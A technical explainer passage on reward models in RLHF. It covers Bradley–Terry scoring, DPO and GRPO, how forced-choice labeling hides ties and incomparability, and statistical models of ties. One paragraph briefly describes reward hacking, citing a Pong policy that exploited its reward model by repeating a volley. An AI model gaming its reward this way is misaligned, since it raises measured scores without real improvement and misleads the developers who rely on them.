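# Should Reward Models Report Ties, Abstentions and Uncertainty?

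## How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI system, so that developers can train that system to produce what people prefer. Developers mainly use reward models to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or an engaging story, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

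Most of these comparisons are forced choices, in which the judge must name a winner. But two replies can be equally good, or good in such different ways that neither is better, and the judge may not know enough to tell. This raises the question of whether a reward model should be able to report a tie, abstain, or indicate how uncertain its score is. The answer depends a good deal on which step of training is involved.

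### From comparison to score

The usual method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and the team trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine model-written replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from the pairs in each ranking, and a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. In the last stage, the policy wrote replies to prompts without human labels, and the reward model judged them in place of the contractors.

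A statistical rule from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the pairs into scores. Each reply gets a number $r$, and the chance that a judge prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Adding five points to every score would change no prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can determine only differences in reward. A score of 1.3 therefore means nothing on its own. What matters is the preference strength, the difference between the scores of two responses to the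 same prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives $A$ a score of 1.3 and $B$ a score of 1.1. The preference strength is the difference, 0.2, and $\sigma(0.2)$ is about 0.55, so the model predicts that $A$ would win 55 comparisons out of 100. A difference of 2 would correspond to 88%, and a difference of zero to 50%.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, where $r_w$ is the winner's score and $r_l$ the loser's:

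$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the labeler chose $A$ in the example, the loss is 0.60 and the adjustment widens the gap a little. If the labeler chose $B$, the loss is 0.80 and the adjustment shrinks or reverses the gap.

A standard reward model already has a continuous output, which can amount to "50%" even when the data contain only forced choices. If 100 people judged the same pair and 55 of them chose $A$, the average loss would be lowest at a reward difference of 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 55%. But when the data contain only one verdict per pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the difference grows, and little limits the difference except similar pairs with the opposite verdict. If the model memorizes its training pairs, even those similar pairs no longer limit it. Ouyang and colleagues made only one pass over their comparisons because further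 passes quickly led to overfitting.

### From score to policy

The policy now writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the reply from the policy $\pi$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized.

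The penalty exists because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that drifts far enough can exploit its weaknesses, raising its measured reward without getting better by the intended standard. This is called reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues observed it in the video game Pong. In one experiment, a program that knew the true game score replaced the human labelers, and the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the game. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

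Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how they turn a score into an update. Most compute an advantage, a signed number that determines how far to raise or lower a response's probability. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for reasoning tasks, samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

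Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the differences between scores. For the two replies with scores 1.3 and 1.1, the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 3.1 and 1.1, a gap ten times as large, would give the same advantages. Real groups are bigger but are rescaled in the same way, so a group of nearly equal scores produces updates of about the same size as a group with widely spread scores.

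A reward model can also be useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a response that scores 1.3 is always chosen over one that scores 1.1, even though the reward model predicts that people would prefer the lower-scoring response 45% of the time.

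Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, give a compact statement of it. The method assigns each reply a score that depends on how much more probable it has become relative to the reference policy:

$$s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

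The loss is then $-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with $s$ in place of $r$. A labeler's arbitrary choice between two equally good replies therefore affects the policy directly, without a reward model to first average it out against similar pairs.

### Scalar models, pairwise models and LLM judges

The reward models discussed so far are scalar models, which read one response and output one number. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. Because each response gets its own score, the resulting preferences can't be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

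A pairwise model reads two responses together and outputs a preference between them, for instance as a probability. It does not score each response separately, so it can prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. It is also awkward to use on groups, because sixteen responses make 120 pairs to compare.

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade or compare responses. It gives its verdict as text. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Under that prompt, the judge writes a short explanation and then gives one of three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie. A scalar model has no symbol for a tie, whereas a developer can add the option to an LLM judge with one line of instructions, though the judge may not use it sensibly.

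Lambert writes that these judges tend to trail ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *HelpSteer3-Preference* when they trained both types on the same human data. Their best scalar model reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of whether a model prefers the correct answer. Their best generative model, which writes a critique before it scores, reached 84.2%, or 85.5% when they averaged 32 critiques per response. The comparison is confounded because the generative model started from a different base model, already trained in reasoning, after an attempt with the scalar model's base had failed. The generative model also needed more than a hundred times as much computation per judgment, which Wang and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to using it in RLHF.

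### Four places where a choice can be forced

This process can force a choice in the label, the loss, the reward model's output, or how developers use that output.

Labelers can report a tie, an abstention or uncertainty only if the labeling interface gives them that option. A labeler who finds $A$ and $B$ equal but must choose one adds a preference to the dataset that they don't have.

The loss is a separate decision, because the standard version has room only for a winner and a loser. Developers who do collect ties can throw them away, or they can split the label in half and train on

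$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. They can also extend the Bradley–Terry model so that a tie has a probability of its own. Even without ties, the loss embodies an assumption about how decisive people are. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, on the grounds that people go on making mistakes however large the difference in quality is.

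A scalar model's output is less rigid than either of these, as the 55% example shows, but it is still limited. Two continuous scores almost never match exactly, so someone has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. A gap near zero also looks the same whether the reward model has learned that the two responses are equally good or was not trained on anything like them.

The way a reward model's output is used can undo careful work at the other three places. The objective of Ouyang and colleagues uses the score as it is, so a gap of 0.2 counts a tenth as much as a gap of 2. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring reply whatever the size of the gap, and GRPO rescales the gaps within each group. Suppose tie labels have taught a reward model to score equally good replies within 0.02 of each other. If a GRPO group contains only such replies, the rescaling can make those gaps as large as the gaps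 between clearly unequal replies in another group. An argument for using ties at one of the four places therefore does not by itself justify using them at the others.

### What labelers have been allowed to answer

In the work that launched modern RLHF, Christiano and colleagues gave labelers more options than most later labelers have had. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. People could pick either clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The team recorded ties as 50/50 labels and excluded comparisons marked "can't tell" from the database.

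The contractors' instructions for one task, in which a pendulum was supposed to point upwards, illustrate the distinction. Contractors could expect many ties, in which the pendulum had fallen down in both clips, and many "can't tells", in which it was off the side of the screen. The paper calls the discarded pairs "incomparable", but the "can't tell" button was for clips that a contractor did not understand or found hard to evaluate, so pressing it was an abstention, a judge's refusal to give a verdict. There was no button for true incomparability, where the judge understands both options but neither is better and they are not equal. Contractors on the Atari tasks were also told to use "can't tell" as little as possible.

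In some runs, Christiano and colleagues had a program label pairs of clips using the true game score, and two clips with no points in either counted as a tie. They remark that ties still carry significant information as long as they are not too common, but they did not test this by training without them.

As reward modeling moved to language models, it gradually came to use a narrower range of labels. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, comparisons carried a score from −1 to 1. For reward modeling, the team treated a score of zero as a 50% label and reduced all other scores to their sign. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their labelers to rank outputs of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. On the remaining comparisons, their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.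 Anthropic's early work, as Lambert recounts, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and reduced the eight points to two for training.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA recently gathered more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, who could call either response slightly better, better or much better than the other. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs too bad to be worth comparing, and the team removed any pair that any annotator marked this way. There was no option for a tie. The team instructed annotators who considered two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one, and to use their own judgment if the lengths were the same. This is a sensible tiebreaker if one dislikes padding, but it adds a preference for brevity in pairs where the annotator saw no difference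 in quality, and gives it the same label as a real slight preference.

The published data contain zeros, which NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the public description of the dataset, defines as "about the same". No annotator could give that answer. The zeros come from averaging. The team kept the three annotations per pair that agreed best, discarded the pair if even these were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. If "apart" means the distance between the highest and the lowest score, a zero arises only when all three annotators answered "slightly better", two in favor of one response and one in favor of the other. Any of the three may have seen a tie and chosen by length, but there is no way to tell from the score alone. Wang and colleagues released these pairs with the rest but did not train their reward models on them.

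## What the absence of a clear preference can mean

A tied vote does not show why it was tied, and the zeros in NVIDIA's data are just one example of this problem. At least five situations can leave two responses without a clear winner, and developers have reason to treat them differently.

### Five situations that look alike

A user asks for a random number between 1 and 10. One response is "4" and the other is "7". The two are equally good, so a labeler who must choose will pick one arbitrarily.

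Suppose a user wants a toast for their father's retirement party, and one response is funny while the other is moving. A judge may find the two incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. If they were equal, any real improvement to one would make it the better toast. But fixing a clumsy sentence in the funny toast might not make it better than the moving one.

Sometimes one response is better, but the judge cannot tell which. If a user asks for a Finnish translation of a clause in a rental contract, and one of the two translations reverses who pays for repairs, a judge who reads no Finnish has no basis for choosing. A judge who reads Finnish could identify the better translation, but no additional knowledge would make "4" or "7" the better response.

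A population can also lack a clear preference because it is split, even if every individual in it has one. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators for each, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response spends 356 words on factors such as style, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, attribute the disagreement to length, because some people want the detail and others don't. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotators who choose opposite winners from annotators who all choose "tie", because only the second group shares an indifference.

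Labelers can make careless mistakes even when one response is obviously better. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, the responses are "Canberra" and "Sydney", and a labeler who knows the answer clicks "Sydney" in a hurry.

A reward model should learn to score the two numbers equally. The Finnish pair should go to someone who reads Finnish, and the vote for Sydney should be discarded. For the necklace, someone has to decide whether to serve the majority, adapt to the individual user or do something else. The toasts may not fit on a single scale. Forced-choice data records all five as wins for one response or the other.

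### What forced votes can determine

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly how much forced votes can reveal about this. In its model, an annotator who reads a pair has one of three reactions: $A$ is better, $B$ is better, or neither. "Neither" covers ties, incomparability, refusals and indecision. The same annotator may react differently on another day, but the probability of each reaction is stable and depends on lasting traits such as the annotator's values and understanding of the task.

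For a particular annotator, let $a$ be the probability of "neither", and let $m$ be the probability of "$A$ is better" minus the probability of "$B$ is better". Someone who always prefers $A$ has $m = 1$, and someone who always prefers $B$ has $m = -1$. Three quantities then describe how the whole population reacts to the pair:

- the average direction, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[m]$, which is positive if people lean towards $A$ overall
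- the persistent disagreement, $\tau = \mathrm{Var}(m)$, which is large if different people reliably lean in different directions
- the non-binary mass, $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[a]$, which is the share of reactions that are "neither"

When the interface forces a choice, Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator whose reaction is "neither" flips a fair coin. On average the coin adds as many votes to $A$ as to $B$, so

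$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1 + \mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula. More votes of the same kind make the estimate of $\mu$ more precise, but they constrain the other two quantities only through these limits:

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \qquad\qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

The limits arise because an annotator who reacts with "neither" 30% of the time can lean towards $A$ or $B$ by at most 0.7. In general, $|m| \le 1 - a$, and averaging this over annotators gives the limit on $\alpha$. Since $m$ lies between −1 and 1, $m^2$ is never larger than $|m|$, so the average of $m^2$ is at most $1 - \alpha$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ from that average gives the variance $\tau$, which is therefore at most $1 - \alpha - \mu^2$. Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every combination within the limits, so no analysis of the votes could narrow them.

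Different populations can produce the same vote share. Suppose 70% of votes go to $A$, which makes $\mu = 0.4$. Every annotator could prefer $A$ 70% of the time and $B$ the rest ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 0$). Or 70% of annotators could always prefer $A$ and 30% always prefer $B$ ($\tau = 0.84$, $\alpha = 0$). Or 40% might always prefer $A$ while the other 60% have no preference and flip a coin, which gives $B$ 30% of the votes although nobody prefers it ($\tau = 0.24$, $\alpha = 0.6$).

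When the vote is even, $\mu$ is zero and the populations that could have produced it differ the most. Saravanan and colleagues describe three. The table also shows how each would respond if a developer asked people twice or let them answer "neither".

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two people disagree (forced choice) | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer (forced choice) | People answer "neither" when allowed |
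|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody wavers between $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer $A$, half always prefer $B$ | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The five situations correspond only loosely to these populations. The necklace produces two camps, and random careless clicking looks like wavering. The numbers, the toasts and the Finnish translations all fall under "nobody has a preference", provided the judges recognize their position.

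Better statistics cannot solve this problem. Any test that uses only forced votes to tell two of these populations apart will be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

The remedy is to collect different data. Two different annotators disagree with probability $(1 - \mu^2)/2$. An annotator who judges the same pair twice gives two different answers with probability $(1 - \mu^2 - \tau)/2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

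$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Persistent disagreement is therefore twice the difference between how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. Wavering adds to both rates, but a division into camps adds only to the rate of disagreement between people.

The InstructGPT labelers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is compatible with either no persistent disagreement or a lot of it. If each labeler would also have contradicted their own earlier answers 27% of the time, as often as they disagreed with one another, there was no persistent disagreement. If they would have done so only 7% of the time, there was a lot, with $\tau$ averaging 0.4.

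If people can answer "neither", the share who do is $\alpha$, and the share who choose $A$ minus the share who choose $B$ is still $\mu$. But this option cannot distinguish a wavering population from two camps, because nobody in either group would choose it. Repeats also leave a gap, since they cannot distinguish wavering from having no preference, so a developer who wants all three quantities needs both kinds of data.

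Saravanan and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 360 comparisons in three equal groups. In the first group, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ were both 0.02, so the right action was to average out the disagreement as noise. The second had a $\tau$ of 0.35, which called for personalization, and the third had an $\alpha$ of 0.35, which called for richer feedback. The same values of $\mu$ occurred in every group, so forced votes could not distinguish the groups. Each comparison received 512 forced votes, between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated judgments, and as many judgments with "neither" allowed. A simple rule then picked an action based on whether the estimates of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ exceeded 0.15.

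With forced votes alone, the rule did no better than chance, which is one in three. Adding repeats let it identify the comparisons that called for personalization, and allowing "neither" instead let it identify those that called for richer feedback. Each version missed the other group, so it could return only two of the three actions and get at most two thirds right. The rule reliably identified all three actions only when it had both repeats and the "neither" option.

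The simulation confirms the algebra, but it contains no human judgments and uses more data than preference datasets usually provide. By Saravanan and colleagues' formula, about 20,000 repeat pairs per comparison guarantee a 95% chance of getting all 360 comparisons right. That is a worst-case bound, and the simulated rule needed far fewer, but MultiPref has only four votes per pair and many datasets have one. A more realistic use of the result is to average the two disagreement rates over thousands of pairs. This would show how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent, but not which pairs it comes from.

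### Where people depart from the model

The fair coin is probably the least realistic assumption. If people without a preference choose $A$ with probability $\lambda$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1 + \mu + (2\lambda - 1)\,\alpha}{2}$$

and the votes no longer determine even the average direction. NVIDIA's instruction to prefer the shorter response in a tie is an extreme case. If everyone followed it on a pair of equally good responses, the shorter one would win unanimously. Letting people answer "neither" solves this problem, but asking them twice does not. If some people habitually break ties by length and others by position on the screen, each will repeat their own choice faithfully, and together they will look like two camps.

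The formula for repeats assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first, so someone who remembers the first answer and sticks to it will seem more decided than they are.

Annotators can persistently disagree without having different values, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator can be consistent while answering a different question, so no consistency check will detect the misunderstanding. The remedy is clearer instructions, since personalization would only preserve it.

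A single "neither" button also groups together the random numbers, the toasts and the Finnish translations, which a developer would want to keep apart. In an appendix, Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer could recover the shares of ties and incomparability by giving each its own button. The result is almost trivial mathematically, and it depends on people using the buttons as intended. Adding buttons also doesn't help when a judge who knows a little Finnish confidently picks the wrong translation.

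### People who judge the same thing twice

Most preference datasets never have the same person judge the same pair twice, so there is little evidence on how often people contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot responses that draw on personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time (34 of 46) when their first verdict had been "much better" and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when it had been "slightly better". With so few judgments, this difference could easily be chance, although it goes in the expected direction. The team considered the slight preferences too unreliable, so it trained and tested its reward model only on the strong ones.

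These figures supply only half of what the formula for $\tau$ requires. The other half, the rate of disagreement between people, is missing because participants judged responses to their own questions, based on their own memories.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which an annotator saw the same prompt and response more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 25 cases as "non-attitudes", in which the annotator has no real opinion but answers anyway, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these 14, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and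 evasive the second. Only four cases looked like careless reading, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt.

The classification is partly circular, since an inconsistent score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because it is for a greeting. But the Kanye West example suggests that incomparability can be mistaken for wavering. If a response is good by one standard and bad by another, a person's verdict may depend on which standard they think of.

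Zhang and colleagues also concluded that carelessness plays a minor role. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. These figures exclude pairs where every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. The team read samples of the disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. Because such errors are easy to miss, the cases with errors may often involve an annotator who could not tell which response was better.

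But neither analysis included repeats, so the idea that these disagreements reflect stable tastes depends on how the researchers interpreted the examples. When three of them labeled the same 50 examples from each dataset, they agreed moderately on the causes (Cohen's kappa was about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Xu and colleagues warn that separating real differences from mistakes is still hard even when annotators explain their labels.

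### How often people declare a tie

People declare ties fairly often when they have the option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were "about the same". Much larger samples come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better response or declare a tie.

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes between them. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9%. Ties were more common between evenly matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin across all pairs. Where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median tie rate was 21.1%, but this figure comes from a handful of pairs, since only six of the 34 in Lee's main analysis were that close.

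People picked a winner about four times out of five even when the models were evenly matched, so a close overall result consists mostly of individual preferences that cancel out.

The absence of a clear preference can also mean that there were too few votes to detect one. Lee calculates that if one model truly wins 56% of decisive votes, an evaluator needs about 730 such votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. An even split among 100 voters is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, and an even split among the four annotators of a MultiPref pair provides almost none.

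Tie rates depend on the judge as well as on the responses. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. The paper interprets this as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but these annotators may instead have been more candid about having no preference.

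### What a draw in the Arena means

Arena-style leaderboards turn votes into a rating for each model, much as in chess. They treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good, so it pulls their ratings together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three Arena datasets with 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that accept images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. This is well above Lee's median, but that figure is for pairs of models and comes from a different sample.

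The team went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each outcome, including draws, from the ratings at that point. They did this once with the usual updates and once without updating the ratings after a draw. Ignoring draws improved accuracy for all four rating systems, by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. This suggests that draws carry little useful information about relative ability. The gains are relative and small. For Elo on the search data, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

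To find out what does predict a draw, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, rate the questions in 3,000 of the text votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as usual on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If a third of votes are normally draws, 46% would be draws on the easiest questions. At most other levels, draws were about as likely as usual, although the most subjective questions produced fewer.

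The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often votes were draws. Draws became slightly rarer only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, with ratios between 0.89 and 0.96. This doesn't fit well with Lee's finding that ties concentrate among evenly matched models. One likely reason is that Lee's sample contained many mismatches. In the median pair, one model won 82% of the decisive votes, and pairs that uneven should produce few ties.

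Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly do not indicate that two models are equally able, but a reward model scores responses, not models. If two models both answer a very easy question correctly, the responses are probably truly tied, even if one model is far more capable. The study therefore gives little reason to discard tie labels when training a reward model. The result for subjective questions is more worrying, because incomparability should be most common in creative tasks. If people seldom declare a draw there, a "tie" button will not identify cases like the two toasts.

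## Ties: giving equality its own probability

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to a judge picking neither response. Statisticians addressed this problem long before reward models existed, and much of the current work on ties builds on two of their solutions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970).

### Two models with room for a tie

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount how the two models arose. Rao and Kupper began with the judge's perception. A judge whose senses aren't sharp enough to notice a small difference will declare a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below some threshold $\alpha$. (Further thresholds would give a scale with answers such as "slightly better".) If $d = r_A - r_B$ is the preference strength and $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, this gives

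$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}} = \sigma(d - \log\theta)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1)\,P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

$A$ must now be ahead by $\log\theta$ to have an even chance of winning outright. The tie parameter $\theta$ is at least 1, and at exactly 1 the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equal responses tie with probability $(\theta - 1)/(\theta + 1)$, so when $\theta = 3$, judges declare ties in half of such pairs.

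Davidson began with an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the ratio of $A$'s wins to $B$'s wins must equal $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$. Rao and Kupper's model violates it. Davidson kept the axiom and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)}$$

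Here the tie parameter $\nu$ is the ratio of ties to decided verdicts when the responses are equal. A value of 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model, and a value of 1 again means half of all equal pairs tie.

In both models, ties become rarer as the preference for one response grows, but they do so faster in Rao and Kupper's. Suppose half the votes are ties when two responses are equally good, and that on some other pair $A$ wins 98% of the votes that aren't ties. Rao and Kupper's model predicts that 12% of all votes on that pair are ties, and Davidson's predicts 22%. With enough votes per pair, a developer could tell which model fits the judges better.

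### What coin flips do to the scores

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when judges behave as Rao and Kupper described but the interface makes them choose. They assume, like Saravanan and colleagues, that a judge who would have declared a tie flips a fair coin. Each response then receives half of the ties, and a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data learns the strength $\hat d$ that matches the resulting vote share:

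$$\sigma(\hat d) = P(A \succ B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

To solve for $\hat d$, one takes the logarithm of $A$'s share divided by $B$'s share and inserts the Rao–Kupper formulas:

$$\hat d = \log\frac{P(A \succ B) + \frac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})}{P(B \succ A) + \frac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})} = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-d}}$$

The last term is the bias. It always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the reward model underestimates how much better the better response is.

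Suppose $\theta = 3$ and the true strength is 1. If judges may declare ties, $A$ wins 47.5% of the time, $B$ wins 10.9%, and 41.5% of verdicts are ties. If they must choose, half of the ties go to $A$, so $A$ wins 68.3% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these forced choices gives a strength of $\log(0.683/0.317)$, or about 0.77.

At $\theta = 3$, the learned strength is about three quarters of the true strength when differences are small. For large differences, the shortfall approaches a maximum of $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51, so a true strength of 5 is learned as about 4.5.

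This bias is a substantial measurement error, as Liu and colleagues say, but its effect on a policy should be milder. The bias never changes which response has the higher score, so best-of-N would make the same choices. GRPO removes the overall scale of the scores. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, shrinking every reward by a quarter has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by a third, and developers already tune $\beta$. Some distortion remains because small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones.

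The formula also treats each pair in isolation. If three responses are spaced one unit apart, it requires learned gaps of 0.77 between neighbors and 1.61 between the best and the worst. Twice 0.77 is 1.54, so a scalar reward model can only approximate the three gaps.

### Discarding, splitting or modeling ties

If a developer has recorded the ties and counts each as half a win for each side, the average effect is the same as with coin flips, which produces the same bias with less random noise.

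Under Davidson's model, discarding the ties is harmless apart from the lost data. If one looks only at decided votes, the tie term in the denominator cancels:

$$P(A \succ B \mid \text{no tie}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Under Rao and Kupper's model the cancellation does not happen, and discarding ties exaggerates the strengths. The table shows the estimates each treatment would give for a pair with a true strength of 1, given unlimited votes and tie parameters at which half of all equal pairs tie.

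| Treatment of ties | Judges follow Rao–Kupper ($\theta = 3$) | Judges follow Davidson ($\nu = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Half a win each, or a coin flip | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Fit the Rao–Kupper model | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Fit the Davidson model | 1.54 | 1.00 |

The size of the harm depends on which tie model is true, and fitting the wrong one can be as bad as discarding ties. Some of these errors matter less than they appear to, because the two models measure strength on different scales. For example, with Davidson's $\nu = 1$, counting each tie as half a win cuts every strength exactly in half, which a developer could undo by halving $\beta$.

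The error goes in the same direction with real votes. Lee recalculated the winning margins between Chatbot Arena models using several ways of handling ties, and found that discarding them gave the most optimistic margins. The choice didn't change the overall conclusion that evaluators would need thousands of votes to separate closely matched models.

Discarding ties shrinks the dataset and, when each pair has only one verdict, may also remove a limit on the score gaps that a reward model can memorize.

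### Training a policy on tied pairs

Researchers have mostly tested tie models inside DPO, where $d$ becomes the difference between the two responses' DPO scores. In the Rao–Kupper version, the loss for a pair with a winner is

$$-\log\sigma(d - \alpha)$$

and the loss for a tied pair, up to a constant, is

$$-\log\sigma(d - \alpha) - \log\sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

The winner now has to lead by a wider margin than in ordinary DPO. On a tied pair, the loss is lowest at $d = 0$, so training pulls the scores together whichever response is ahead. Ordinary DPO would keep raising the score of whichever response happened to be labeled "chosen".

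Chen and colleagues tested both tie models on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They got about 16,000 pairs for Chinese to English and far fewer for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a policy with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest score difference for each post as a tie.

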